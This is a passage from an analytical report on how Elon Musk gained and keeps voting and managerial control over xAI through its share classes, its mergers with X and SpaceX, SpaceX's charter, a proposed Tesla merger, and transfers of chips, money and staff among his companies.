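Sutskever replied on 20 September, in an email titled "Honest Thoughts" that also gave Brockman's views. He objected that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. They feared he would keep it even if he did not currently intend to. They reminded him that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, and that he worried Demis Hassabis might create one at DeepMind. They thought it was a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

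Musk replied the same day, saying he had had enough. His partners could leave and start something themselves, or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. His complaint was reasonable, because he was OpenAI's most important donor and suspected that he was giving away money so that other people could build a startup. Someone who provides most of a new company's money often controls it at first. He has since argued in court that his former partners abandoned the nonprofit's mission by turning OpenAI into a business.

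In early 2018 Musk supported attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, whose revenue could pay for computers. OpenAI's other leaders did not agree, and he left its board that February. In 2026 he did something very similar when he made xAI part of SpaceX.

### A private company in Nevada

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023. That month he also signed an open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months. When he introduced the company in July, he said he would still have preferred a pause but did not think one was realistic.

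xAI began as a benefit corporation with a stated public purpose. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing Nevada records, that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for neglecting its own public mission. The change probably made little practical difference, because outsiders generally cannot sue to enforce a benefit corporation's purpose, and Musk had the votes to choose the directors. But it removed one legal reason a director could have given for putting safety ahead of profit.

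SpaceX's prospectus confirms that Musk had a majority of xAI's votes from 2023 to 2025, but does not disclose how much of the company he owned. It also lists the preferred shares that xAI sold to raise money, but leaves out shares that X and SpaceX held.

| Series of xAI preferred shares | Price per share | Money raised by the end of 2025 | Votes per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | $0.75 billion | 10 |
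| B | $11.97 | $7.0 billion | 1 |
| C | $21.65 | $6.0 billion | 1 |
| D | $36.56 | $4.4 billion | 1 |
| E | $75.46 | $13.5 billion | 1 |

Series A holders put in 2.4% of this money and had 87% of the votes attached to these shares. The prospectus does not name them, and xAI's common shares had votes too, so 87% is not Musk's share of the total. But the table shows how xAI could raise almost $31 billion from later investors while giving them very few votes.

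Those investors did get some financial protection. If xAI was sold or closed, they could recover what they had paid before common shareholders received anything. They would also have received any dividends first, though xAI never declared one. None of these rights let them decide what xAI trained or released. Some may have negotiated further rights in private contracts.

At xAI, Musk had the control that his partners at OpenAI had refused him. The company was private, and private companies in the United States do not normally have to disclose their accounts, their owners, their executives' pay or their dealings with their controller's other businesses. An outsider could find out that xAI had an expensive data center and a chatbot called Grok, but not how much money it was losing or how many votes Musk had.

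### The merger with X

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and renamed it X. On 28 March 2025 he put X and xAI under a new holding company, X.AI Holdings. Each X share became 2.776 shares in the holding company, and each share of the old xAI became one. Owners kept the same class of common stock, so those with high-vote shares before the merger also had them after it.

Musk announced that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). On those figures, X's owners received about 29% of the combined company. The price was high compared with some earlier estimates of X's value. In 2024, the investment firm Fidelity had valued its stake in X at less than a quarter of what it had paid. X also owned 250 million of xAI's Series A shares, which were rising quickly in value and were worth about $5.4 billion at the price of xAI's most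 recent share sale, $21.65.

Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, which made the deal a related-party transaction (one between a company and a person or firm with power over it). Neither company publicly disclosed who had approved the price. One xAI investor told Reuters that Musk had not asked investors for their approval. He may not have needed it, since he held a majority of the votes in both companies.

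X's users constantly write posts, which xAI could use to train Grok and supply it with current news. X also made Grok available to hundreds of millions of people. Much of this was already happening before the merger, because Grok had been available in X since late 2023. But while the companies were separate, X's shareholders other than Musk could have complained that xAI was paying too little for the data. After the merger, they owned part of xAI and had less reason to object.

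X brought in advertising revenue too, but probably not much spare cash. It owed about $12.6 billion at the end of 2024, and its main lenders had first claim on nearly all its assets. That year, X and xAI together had revenue of $2.62 billion and interest costs of $1.58 billion, almost all of them on X's debt.

The merger did not change whose orders xAI's staff followed, but it made it easier for Musk to combine a powerful AI model with a network where many people get their news. X's other investors became part-owners of an AI developer, and xAI's investors took on X's debts and legal problems. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, its Irish subsidiary, xAI and Musk a total of €120 million over X's blue check marks, advertising records and restrictions on researchers. They have challenged the decision in court.

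### SpaceX buys xAI

Ten months after the X merger, xAI needed much more money. The business now reported as SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and spent $12.7 billion on data centers and other equipment. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. The prospectus does not settle whether those businesses supplied much of the revenue. Tesla's direct payments to X and xAI were tiny in 2025, and the accounts leave out anything SpaceX paid them.

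SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* gives the reported values as $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI, which would entitle xAI's owners to a fifth of the combined company. Each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares, and SpaceX later split each of its shares into five.

The price mattered to other shareholders. Valuing xAI at $125 billion would have reduced its owners' share of the combined company to about 11%, leaving more for SpaceX's owners. When one person controls both companies in a merger, directors often ask an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a written judgment on whether the price is fair to shareholders. TaxProf Blog reports that no bank gave one for this merger.

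Some evidence suggests that the price was reasonable. Investors had recently paid $75.46 for each Series E share of xAI, and the merger used the same price. But SpaceX already owned shares in xAI, Tesla had agreed to invest, and other late buyers may have expected a merger, so the Series E price is imperfect evidence of what an independent investor would pay.

The 2025 results make xAI look expensive. X and xAI brought in 17% of the combined revenue, and their $6.4 billion operating loss was larger than the $3.8 billion profit from rockets and satellites. A buyer could still have justified the price by expecting AI to grow much faster than the rest of SpaceX.

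SpaceX probably used a reverse triangular merger, according to TaxProf Blog, which relied on Nevada records and press reports. In this kind of deal, the buyer creates a temporary subsidiary that merges into the target, and the target survives as a subsidiary of the buyer. SpaceX may then have merged xAI's holding company into another new subsidiary, leaving X and the original xAI business under that subsidiary.

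In this structure, the buyer is not itself one of the merging companies, so its shareholders usually have no vote. The target's shareholders do vote, but Musk had a majority at xAI. Some investors in the two companies were not consulted. If SpaceX had been listed on Nasdaq, the exchange's rules would generally have required a shareholder vote, because SpaceX was increasing its stock by more than 20% for the purchase. Musk would have won that vote, but SpaceX would first have had to send shareholders a document explaining the deal.

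Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, also had an interest on both sides. His investment firm, Valor Equity Partners, was leasing computers to xAI. He might still have judged the merger fairly, but his conflict would have made an independent bank's opinion more useful.

Keeping xAI in a subsidiary was also meant to protect SpaceX from xAI's debts. This protection was incomplete from the first day, because acquiring so much debt put SpaceX in technical default on its own credit agreement with a group of banks. SpaceX had not borrowed anything under that agreement in 2025, and the banks waived the default a month later, on 2 March. That same day, SpaceX used a new $20 billion loan to pay off most of what X and xAI owed. The old loans had carried interest of roughly 10% to 12%, and the new one was much cheaper because lenders could rely on SpaceX to repay it. But SpaceX was now responsible for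 debt that the subsidiary had kept separate.

### What the SpaceX deal changed

Until February, xAI had to raise money from outside investors every few months. These investors had few votes, but they could refuse to provide more money, which was probably the strongest practical limit on what Musk could build. After the merger, he could use money from SpaceX's satellite internet business, Starlink, and borrow on SpaceX's credit. SpaceX's accounts list Musk, its chief executive, as the person who divides resources among rockets, satellites and AI. He could therefore start a larger training run without first finding a new investor.

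The merger also strengthened Musk's position as a shareholder. Owners of high-vote xAI shares received SpaceX shares with ten votes each, and other owners received shares with one vote each. The ten-vote shares carried 79% of the votes SpaceX issued in the exchange. In March SpaceX replaced a separate pay award Musk had from xAI with 302 million ten-vote shares. He will own them outright only if SpaceX's value rises enough and the company builds enormous data centers in space, but he can already vote them, which adds nearly one percentage point to his share of the votes.

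The outside investors in xAI gave up their right to be repaid first. In exchange, they got shares in a much larger company and would soon be able to sell those shares. Only employees and other people working for xAI could take cash instead, at $75.46 a share, and SpaceX paid out $2.9 billion. SpaceX's existing shareholders, who had invested in rockets and satellites, now owned an AI developer that was losing money and facing lawsuits. In March 2026 the city of Baltimore sued SpaceX, along with X and xAI, over sexualized images made with Grok.

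The merger put xAI inside a company that the American government depends on. SpaceX is NASA's biggest launch partner, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. If the government wanted to punish xAI severely, it would now have to consider how that might affect its own access to space.

### Why the accounts treat the three firms as one

When one company buys another, it usually records the target's assets at their current value. If it pays more than that, it lists the difference as goodwill. The buyer includes the target's revenue and losses only from the day of the purchase.

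SpaceX accounted for its merger with xAI as a reorganization. Accounting rules treat a merger this way if the same person controlled both companies beforehand, because the assets have only moved from one part of his holdings to another. Musk held a majority of the votes at SpaceX, xAI and X in all the years covered by the accounts. SpaceX therefore combined the three companies' assets at their existing book values, recorded no new goodwill, and restated its past results as though they had always been one business.

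This is the best public evidence that Musk controlled xAI before SpaceX bought it. It is much stronger than press estimates of his stake, because independent auditors examined the accounts and a company can be sued if its prospectus is wrong on such a basic point.

The same treatment hides some of what he did with that control. The $250 billion price does not appear as an asset on SpaceX's balance sheet, which showed total assets of $102 billion at the end of March 2026. The restated accounts also remove past dealings among the three companies, and SpaceX did not provide separate accounts for xAI or X. Investors cannot tell from these accounts what xAI paid X for its posts or whether X would have made money by itself.

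### What the stock-market listing revealed

Most of this became public only because SpaceX filed a prospectus to sell shares. An earlier TaxProf Blog post on the xAI deal warned that all information about the structure was indirect or speculative. It called the purchase an all-stock deal, although it noted that some employees had received cash. The prospectus disclosed the amount of cash, the exchange ratios, the debts, the default and the terms of xAI's shares.

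It also let investors check figures that reporters had repeated. Wealth Professional reported that SpaceX spent about $20 billion on xAI in 2025, but that figure was capital spending for the whole company, and AI received 61% of it.

SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) announced a price of $135 a share on 11 June. Including the extra shares that the banks bought, the sale raised about $86 billion before fees, nearly seven times what the AI segment had spent on equipment in 2025. Musk's share of the votes fell from 85.1% to about 84.3%, counting the shares he could get by using his stock options. The often-quoted figure of 82.3% after the sale leaves out those shares, so comparing it with 85.1% exaggerates the fall.

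As a listed company, SpaceX has to report its results every quarter. In the three months to June, AI brought in $2.56 billion, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The shares still fell more than 8% after the report. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed by $18B* (2026) linked the fall to capital spending of $18 billion, billions more than analysts had expected. Investors can now react to Musk's AI spending by selling their shares, but they still cannot outvote him.

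But they learn about it late. SpaceX published those results on 4 August, when some of the spending was already four months old, which would be a long delay in a fast takeoff.

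## The SpaceX charter and the proposed merger with Tesla

The new charter and bylaws that SpaceX wrote for its June 2026 share sale give Musk several protections that Zuckerberg, Page and Brin lack. These protections could soon matter outside SpaceX too, because Musk wants to merge it with Tesla, his electric car and robot company, where he has only about a fifth of the votes.

### Why reports of his stake disagree

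Press reports of Musk's economic stake in SpaceX range from about 41% to 48%, and of his share of the votes from 79% to 85%. The figures differ mostly because of two blocks of Class B shares. The first is 1,302 million performance shares, which he can already vote but will own outright only if SpaceX meets certain goals. Those goals include a Mars colony of a million people, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. The second is 350 million shares that he could buy with stock options but can't vote until he does.

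The percentages below are calculated from the holdings SpaceX listed for 1 May 2026. The last column includes the extra shares the banks bought.

| Way of counting | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Stake with performance shares | 48.4% | 46.1% |
| Stake without performance shares | 42.4% | 40.1% |
| Votes he could cast | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Votes if he used his options | 85.1% | 84.3% |

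In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put Musk's stake at 42% of the company and 79% of the votes. Both figures are consistent with a count that excludes the performance shares. Excluding them is a reasonable way to measure his wealth, but it understates his votes.

The prospectus figure of 82.3% after the sale is lower partly because it uses a share count from 31 March. By 1 May there were about 93 million fewer Class B shares, probably because other holders had converted theirs, and this raised Musk's percentage. So 83.4% is probably closer to the share of votes he could cast on the day the sale closed.

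Musk's position has probably changed little since. He promised the banks not to sell any shares for 366 days, and SpaceX would have to issue about 770 million new Class A shares to lower his voting power by one percentage point. A fair estimate for December 2026 is that he holds 82% to 84% of the votes and, depending on the performance shares, 40% to 46% of the company.

### How little stock he needs

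Musk has enough votes to elect the whole board even without any other provision in the charter. The rule that Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors protects his control if he sells shares.

To use this right, Musk needs more than half of the Class B shares, however small the class becomes. Other people held about 384 million Class B shares in May. Any Class B share Musk sells turns into Class A, so he would keep his majority of Class B as long as he held slightly more than 384 million of these shares. That is about 2.9% of SpaceX's stock, while Zuckerberg needs about 9.1% of Meta's to keep his majority there.

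Musk's performance shares alone are more than three times that number. If the award stayed in force, he could sell every share he owns outright, keep about 46% of all votes, and still choose most of the directors. Having his own money at risk is supposed to make a founder careful, and this rule would let Musk take nearly all of his out. He would still want the share price to rise, since the performance shares depend on it, but he would lose much less if it fell.

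Under its charter, SpaceX cannot issue enough Class A shares to end Musk's majority of all votes. It would have to issue about 42 billion more, and the charter allows only 36 billion in total, including those already issued. If SpaceX issued all the remaining shares to other people, Musk would still have about 58% of the votes.

The charter also lets SpaceX issue new ten-vote Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities connected with them, so directors who fell out with him could not issue a block of Class B to an ally. As at Meta, existing Class B shares keep their ten votes if they pass to relatives or to certain trusts and charities. The charter does not end the extra votes after a set number of years, and Musk's heirs could inherit his control.

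In theory, the directors could get around this by creating up to 2.4 billion preferred shares and deciding how many votes each one carries, without asking the shareholders. But the stock exchange generally requires a shareholder vote before a company issues new shares carrying votes equal to 20% or more of the existing total, and Musk could replace most of the board in a day.

The charter also authorizes 10 billion Class C shares with no votes. SpaceX reclassified the Class C shares it had before the offering, so none were outstanding once the sale was complete. Zuckerberg and Meta's directors argued for eight months over creating a non-voting class, which SpaceX's charter already includes. Selling all 10 billion shares at the June price of $135 could in principle raise $1.35 trillion without diluting Musk's voting power.

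### A chief executive whom the board cannot dismiss

Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. He holds 93% of that class, so nobody can remove him from those posts unless he agrees. The rule does not mention his post as chief technical officer. The board could take that title away, but he would still be in charge of the engineers as chief executive.

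This protects Musk during the time he would need to replace the directors. He can already replace most of them, which is the power Bebchuk said controlling shareholders usually rely on, so the protection might otherwise seem redundant. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg in an afternoon, and he might need three weeks to get a new board that would reappoint him. In those weeks somebody else would run the company and could cancel a training run or change the passwords. Alphabet's directors could dismiss Pichai just as quickly.

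SpaceX's directors cannot get even a day of this. They can still vote to forbid a release or refuse to pay for a data center, because the chief executive works under the board's authority. But they would then depend on Musk, whom they had just overruled, to carry out their decision.

Other terms make such a vote less likely. SpaceX is a controlled company under the stock exchange's rules, and it told investors it would use the exemptions that come with that status. These free it from needing a majority of independent directors, or fully independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. Class A shareholders have no separate vote, because the charter opts out of the class votes that Texas law would otherwise give them.

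The charter also lets Musk take some business opportunities elsewhere. A director who learns of an opportunity ordinarily has to offer it to the company first. SpaceX gives up that claim against its directors, including Musk, unless the opportunity came to them solely through their work for SpaceX. If Musk started a new AI project at Tesla or in a private company of his own, SpaceX's other shareholders would find it hard to argue that the project belonged to SpaceX. They therefore can't assume that his most valuable AI work will always be inside SpaceX.

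### Suing Musk, or proposing something he dislikes

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder sometimes sue him, usually through a derivative suit, in which they bring a claim on the company's behalf against the people running it. SpaceX's bylaws allow derivative suits only by shareholders with at least 3% of the shares, or about 395 million shares worth $53 billion at the June price. Investors may combine their holdings to reach 3%, but even a large pension fund would need many partners.

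Investors who want to sue over their own losses face different obstacles. SpaceX's bylaws require nearly all disputes to go to the Texas Business Court, a state court for company cases, and shareholders give up the right to a jury. They also cannot sue as a group unless SpaceX agrees. Someone who lost $5,000 would have to sue alone and would spend far more on the case than they could recover.

Under these terms, arbitration is a fallback, though press accounts often describe it as mandatory. Private arbitrators would decide the case instead of a judge if another court made a final decision not to send it to the Business Court. The arbitration would take place in Houston. If more than three similar claims arrived within three years, all but the first would wait until the arbitrators had decided that one. SpaceX concedes that a court might refuse to enforce some of these terms.

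Shareholders who want to put a proposal to a vote, such as a request for a report on AI safety, must also have held $1 million of voting stock, or 3% of it, for six months. They must also solicit (ask for the support of) the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk has about 17% between them, so anyone proposing something he opposes must first ask him to support it. He can't block the proposal by refusing, but he can then vote it down. Last spring's proposals at Meta and Alphabet failed too, but they showed how many of the other shareholders disagreed with the founders, and SpaceX's rule will make such evidence scarcer.

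### The objections and SpaceX's answer

The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include many of America's public pension funds, wrote to Musk and his directors on 9 June, two days before SpaceX priced its shares. In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the Council accepted that founder-led companies can create a great deal of value, but objected that these terms, taken together, would leave buyers of Class A shares with little ability to hold anyone accountable.

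It asked for one vote per share, or at least for the extra votes to end after seven years unless each class of shares voted to keep them. It also asked for two-thirds of the directors to be independent, and for either an independent chair or a lead director with real power over what the board discusses. It objected to the limits on lawsuits and to SpaceX's move from Delaware to Texas, which made some of those limits possible.

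A less obvious objection concerned when existing shareholders could sell. American law gives investors a strong claim if a prospectus contains a serious falsehood, but they have to show that their shares came from that offering. This becomes practically impossible once insiders' older shares are trading in the same market. Companies usually keep those older shares off the market for 180 days, but SpaceX let some holders start selling two trading days after its first quarterly results, which came out in early August, less than two months after the offering.

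The letter contains two mistakes. It says Musk's voting power would rise from 85.1% to 88.4% after the sale, but selling new Class A shares to the public could only lower his share of the vote, and the prospectus gives 84.4%. The letter also mentions only the 3% test for shareholder proposals and omits the $1 million alternative, which many members of the group that sent it could easily meet. Neither mistake affects the main argument.

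SpaceX does not appear to have answered the letter publicly, and it went ahead with the ten-vote shares and the Class B directors. In its prospectus, SpaceX argues that the terms discourage coercive takeovers and push potential buyers to negotiate with the board first, which could produce a better offer. It defends the rules on lawsuits as a way to have courts apply Texas law consistently.

The takeover argument is weak while Musk has over 80% of the votes, because nobody could buy SpaceX against his wishes. It would be stronger if he had sold most of his shares, but then the terms would protect a man with a small stake from the owners of nearly all of the company, which is what the Council was worried about.

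### Tesla, where he can be outvoted

Tesla has one class of shares with one vote each. According to SpaceX's filings, Musk held about 20% of them in November 2025. As Tesla's chief executive, he gives orders there much as he does at SpaceX. But Tesla's directors could dismiss him, and he could not replace them without other shareholders' votes.

Musk has complained about this for years, for reasons that have more to do with AI than with cars. On an earnings call in October 2025, he worried that he might help to "build this enormous robot army", meaning Tesla's humanoid robots, and then be ousted, IBTimes UK reported. According to press reports, he also told investors in 2025 that he did not want so many votes that they could not remove him if he went crazy. That is a sensible standard, but SpaceX's charter does not meet it, because only Musk himself could remove him.

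In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give Elon Musk about $1 trillion in stock. To earn all of it, he has to raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet targets that include a million robotaxis and a million humanoid robots. Tesla's board estimated that the full award would give him about 29% of the votes. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist at the University of Delaware, called the pay package a distraction from "the real story, which is complete control".

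Tesla's other shareholders have not used their power against Musk so far. On 3 December 2026 they re-elected him, the chair Robyn Denholm, and JB Straubel to three-year terms, and backed executives' pay in an advisory vote, including about $158 billion in awards for Musk. The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting* reported that Calpers, California's public pension fund, opposed all three directors because it thought they were not independent enough of Musk. Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported the three but voted against the pay.

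### The merger talks

Musk announced on SpaceX's earnings call on 20 October 2026 that SpaceX and Tesla had each formed a special committee of independent directors to consider a merger. He said shareholders had asked for the committees. He is excluded from the talks because he runs both companies, and called the arrangement "an odd kabuki dance", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX, Tesla Form Independent Committees To Explore Merger*. He said he personally thought a merger was a good idea. His reasons included shared work on AI software, chip design, robotics and Terafab, a chipmaking project the companies already run together.

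Denholm leads Tesla's three-member committee (CNA's *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom*). It is hard to find people at either company without a connection to the other. Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026) reports that Ira Ehrenpreis sits on both boards, and both companies list him as independent. Musk's brother Kimbal, a Tesla director, is also excluded from the talks. Tesla owns about 19 million SpaceX shares, received in exchange for its investment in xAI.

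The two companies would approve a merger in very different ways. SpaceX has said a merger needs Musk's approval, so he can reject whatever the committees agree on even though he takes no part in their meetings. The committees know this, so they have little reason to spend months on terms he would refuse.

The merger needs votes in favor from more than half of all Tesla shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it. Musk called this "quite a high hurdle". If he votes his own fifth of the shares in favor, the merger will need support from about 38% of the rest.

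Price is the main difficulty. Musk owns a bigger fraction of SpaceX than of Tesla, so a low price for Tesla would generally suit him. But his Tesla pay plan gives him a reason to want a high one. If a buyer acquired Tesla at a valuation of $2 trillion or more, he could earn some of the plan's shares without meeting its targets for robots and robotaxis. Tesla was worth about $1.6 trillion in the autumn. SpaceX's investors already worry about paying too much for Tesla, and since Musk confirmed the talks, Tesla's shares have risen nearly 14% while SpaceX's have fallen about 6%.

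Governments could object too. SpaceX is a major American defense contractor, and Tesla has a large business in China.

Denholm told Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December that the two committees were making progress but had not reached an agreement and could not guarantee one. A merger was not on the agenda, and she and Musk took no questions about it. *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) reported that Will Rhind, who runs an investment firm with funds tied to both companies, saw the boards' speed in forming their committees as a sign of "a serious proposal, not a trial balloon". Bloomberg had reported in November that the companies might announce a deal as early as December.

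### Who would control Tesla's AI and robots

How a merger would affect Musk's votes depends on which company's shares remain. Barclays analysts estimated that if SpaceX bought Tesla, Musk would own about 37% of the combined company and have about 56% of the votes.

Barclays' second number looks low. At market values of $1.85 trillion for SpaceX and $1.6 trillion for Tesla, SpaceX would issue about 11.4 billion new shares to Tesla's owners. If those were Class A shares and Musk kept all his Class B shares, he would have about 74% of the votes. Barclays may have assumed that he would give up some of his votes, or that SpaceX would pay another way.

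| Situation | Musk's stake | Musk's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla now | About 20% | About 20% |
| Tesla if he completes the 2025 pay plan | About 29% | About 29% |
| SpaceX buys Tesla, Barclays estimate | 37% | 56% |
| SpaceX buys Tesla with Class A shares at market values | 34% | 74% |
| Merged company with one vote per share | 34% | 34% |

The last row shows what Musk would give up by agreeing to Tesla's rules. He would still be by far the biggest shareholder, but the others could outvote him. SpaceX can't merge without his consent, so this is unlikely to happen unless he chooses it. If SpaceX's present charter stayed in force, he would get a majority of the votes without building any of the million robots, and Tesla's shareholders would lose the power to remove him.

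Musk's daily authority at Tesla would change much less. He can already tell its engineers what to work on, and its board seldom resists him in public. But Tesla's directors now have a duty to its shareholders, and people other than Musk hold most of the shares. If he wanted to hand Tesla's robot software to xAI, or put Grok in charge of the robots, the directors could ask what Tesla was getting in return. In a merged company, the software and the robots would have the same owner, so directors would have little reason to ask.

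In a takeoff, Tesla's robots could matter more than its cars. A founder with very capable AI still needs people to build data centers, replace failed chips and keep the power on, and those people can refuse. Large numbers of robots that did this work reliably would take away some of their leverage, and Musk would control both the robots and the AI that ran them. Tesla is a long way from having such robots. There is also reason to be cautious about Musk's dates. He told shareholders in December that Tesla's cars were "very close" to letting drivers sleep until they arrived, and he had told them the same thing in 2025.

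## Chips, money and staff moved among Musk's companies

Zuckerberg has to get what Meta lacks from people who can refuse, as Sutskever and Murati did. Musk runs several companies that need the same processors, engineers and electrical equipment. If xAI is short of something that Tesla has, he can give the orders at both companies.

He can do this even without a majority of Tesla's votes, because he is its chief executive.

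These companies have different outside shareholders, so a transfer can help some and hurt others. Suppose Musk moved something worth a dollar from Tesla to SpaceX, and SpaceX paid nothing for it. With 20% of Tesla and at least 40% of SpaceX, he would lose 20 cents on his Tesla stake and gain at least 40 cents on his SpaceX stake. Tesla's other shareholders would lose 80 cents. If SpaceX paid a fair price, nobody would lose. To judge a transfer, an outsider needs to know its price and the reason for it as well as its direction, but often only the direction is public.

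### Processors reserved for Tesla

In late 2023, AI developers were competing for the H100, Nvidia's main processor for training models. That December, Nvidia staff wrote in an internal memo that Musk was putting X's computers ahead of Tesla's. X would get 12,000 H100s that Nvidia had reserved for Tesla, and Tesla would get the 12,000 that X had ordered for January and June. CNBC revealed the memo in June 2024. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X*, the swap delayed delivery of more than $500 million worth of processors to Tesla by months.

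Tesla was due to get its chips eventually, but it gave up its place in the queue. The reported terms include no payment for that place, which was valuable while H100s were scarce.

Musk answered that Tesla "had no place to send the Nvidia chips to turn them on", as Data Center Dynamics reported, and that they would have sat in a warehouse. He said an extension to Tesla's Texas factory, then almost complete, would house 50,000 H100s to train its self-driving software. His explanation is plausible, because the extension was still unfinished six months after the memo.

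But nothing Musk told Tesla's investors revealed the swap. On an earnings call in April 2024, he said Tesla was running 35,000 H100s and would have 85,000 by the end of the year. Nvidia staff wrote in emails that his comments on Tesla's spending conflicted with its bookings.

Tesla's board does not appear to have voted on the swap. Musk judged that Tesla could spare the chips, and he also controlled the company that received them. A chief executive with no stake in X might have agreed to the same swap, but would probably have asked for something in return.

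### Investments, loans and batteries

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI. Musk controlled both companies and both were private, so he did not have to persuade public shareholders.

Musk wrote that month that Tesla would have invested in xAI long ago if the decision were his, and he promised a shareholder vote. The vote, on a shareholder's nonbinding proposal, took place in November 2025. About 1.06 billion votes favored an investment, 916 million opposed it, and 473 million were abstentions. Tesla counts abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with 43% support.

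In January 2026 Tesla's board agreed to buy about $2 billion of xAI's Series E preferred shares. The company told shareholders that it was getting the same terms as other investors and that the deal would help it bring AI into physical products.

The share count in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), a version of its prospectus, is consistent with that amount. Tesla held 18,990,195 SpaceX shares in May. Before the five-for-one split and the merger, which converted each xAI share into 0.1433 SpaceX shares, that holding would have been 26.5 million xAI shares. At $75.46 each, they would have cost almost exactly $2 billion. Tesla's holding was worth $2.56 billion at SpaceX's offering price in June. Tesla's shareholders therefore had a paper gain, but only because SpaceX had bought xAI at a price that Musk's companies set.

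Musk also borrowed $1 billion from SpaceX in October 2022, the month he bought Twitter, and repaid it with interest in November, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023. The prospectus lists no loans to him, but its chapter on dealings with insiders goes back only to January 2023.

The amounts below come from that chapter, except the amount for Tesla's purchase of xAI shares, which comes from the calculation above. All figures are in millions of dollars, and a dash means the chapter lists no amount.

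| Who paid whom, and for what | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX to Tesla, goods and services | 11 | 4 | 147 | 4 |
| xAI to Tesla, goods and services | – | 191 | 506 | 303 |
| Tesla to xAI, services | – | – | 2 | 1 |
| Tesla to X, advertising | – | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Tesla to SpaceX, use of aircraft | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Tesla to xAI, shares | – | – | – | 2,000 |
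| xAI to Valor, computer leases | – | – | 885 | 1,917 |

xAI bought $1 billion of goods and services from Tesla in these 28 months. Most of the money went on Megapacks, container-sized batteries that help to power its data centers, according to Electrek (2026). In April 2026 alone xAI bought $269 million worth. It needs batteries and Tesla sells them, so the purchases have an obvious business reason. But Tesla had also become a part-owner of its customer, and an outsider can't easily tell whether xAI would have bought as many from an unrelated supplier, or at what price.

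SpaceX assures investors that its own purchases from Tesla were on terms at least as good as an unrelated company would have offered. It gives no such assurance about xAI's much larger purchases.

SpaceX's own purchases rose from $4 million to $147 million in 2025, mainly because it bought $131 million worth of Tesla's Cybertruck pickups at full list price. Electrek argues that this inflated the truck's sales figures. A buyer with no connection to Tesla would surely have asked for a discount on an order that size. The deal probably benefited Tesla, where Musk has the smaller stake, so deals between his companies do not always favor the one in which he has the larger stake.

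Tesla reported $573 million of revenue from Musk's other companies, while SpaceX and xAI recorded $653 million of purchases for 2025. The difference may be due to timing, since a company can order something in one year and pay for it in the next.

The biggest payments went to Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias. Valor's three leases of computing equipment will cost $20.2 billion over their full terms, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Leasing let xAI use processors without paying for them up front. It also gave Gracias, one of the directors who supervise Musk, a strong reason to stay on good terms with Musk.

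Under a policy SpaceX adopted for its June share sale, its audit committee must now review most deals over $120,000 with insiders. A committee member with an interest in a deal cannot vote on it. The prospectus chapter does not name anyone who approved the earlier deals.

### Engineers

CNBC reported that more than 50 Tesla employees were working at Twitter within days of Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022. Most came from Tesla's driver-assistance software team. Musk testified the following month, in a trial over his Tesla pay, that they had volunteered to help him assess Twitter's engineers after hours for a few days. That would have cost Tesla very little, but an engineer may find it hard to refuse a request from the man who runs the company.

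Moves to xAI were permanent. In 2024 Ethan Knight, a machine-learning scientist, left Tesla for xAI. Musk wrote that Knight had been about to join OpenAI, so Tesla would have lost him anyway. That may be true, because rivals were offering Tesla's AI engineers a lot of money. But Musk, as Tesla's chief executive, was the person best placed to make Knight a better offer to stay.

Directors have little opportunity to object when staff move between Musk's companies, because engineers are free to resign without a board vote. These moves don't appear in the accounts either, though losing the person who understands a training system could hurt a company more than waiting six months for chips.

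### A chip plant and shared software

Despite Musk's control over his companies, they still depend on Nvidia and the factories that make its chips. Terafab, a joint project of SpaceX and Tesla, is his attempt to change that. Yu (2026) writes in *Inside Terafab* that the project is meant to secure computing capacity for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. The plant would make, package and test chips on a single site in Grimes County, Texas. The chips would go into Tesla's robots and robotaxis, AI data centers on the ground, and the data centers SpaceX wants to put in space.

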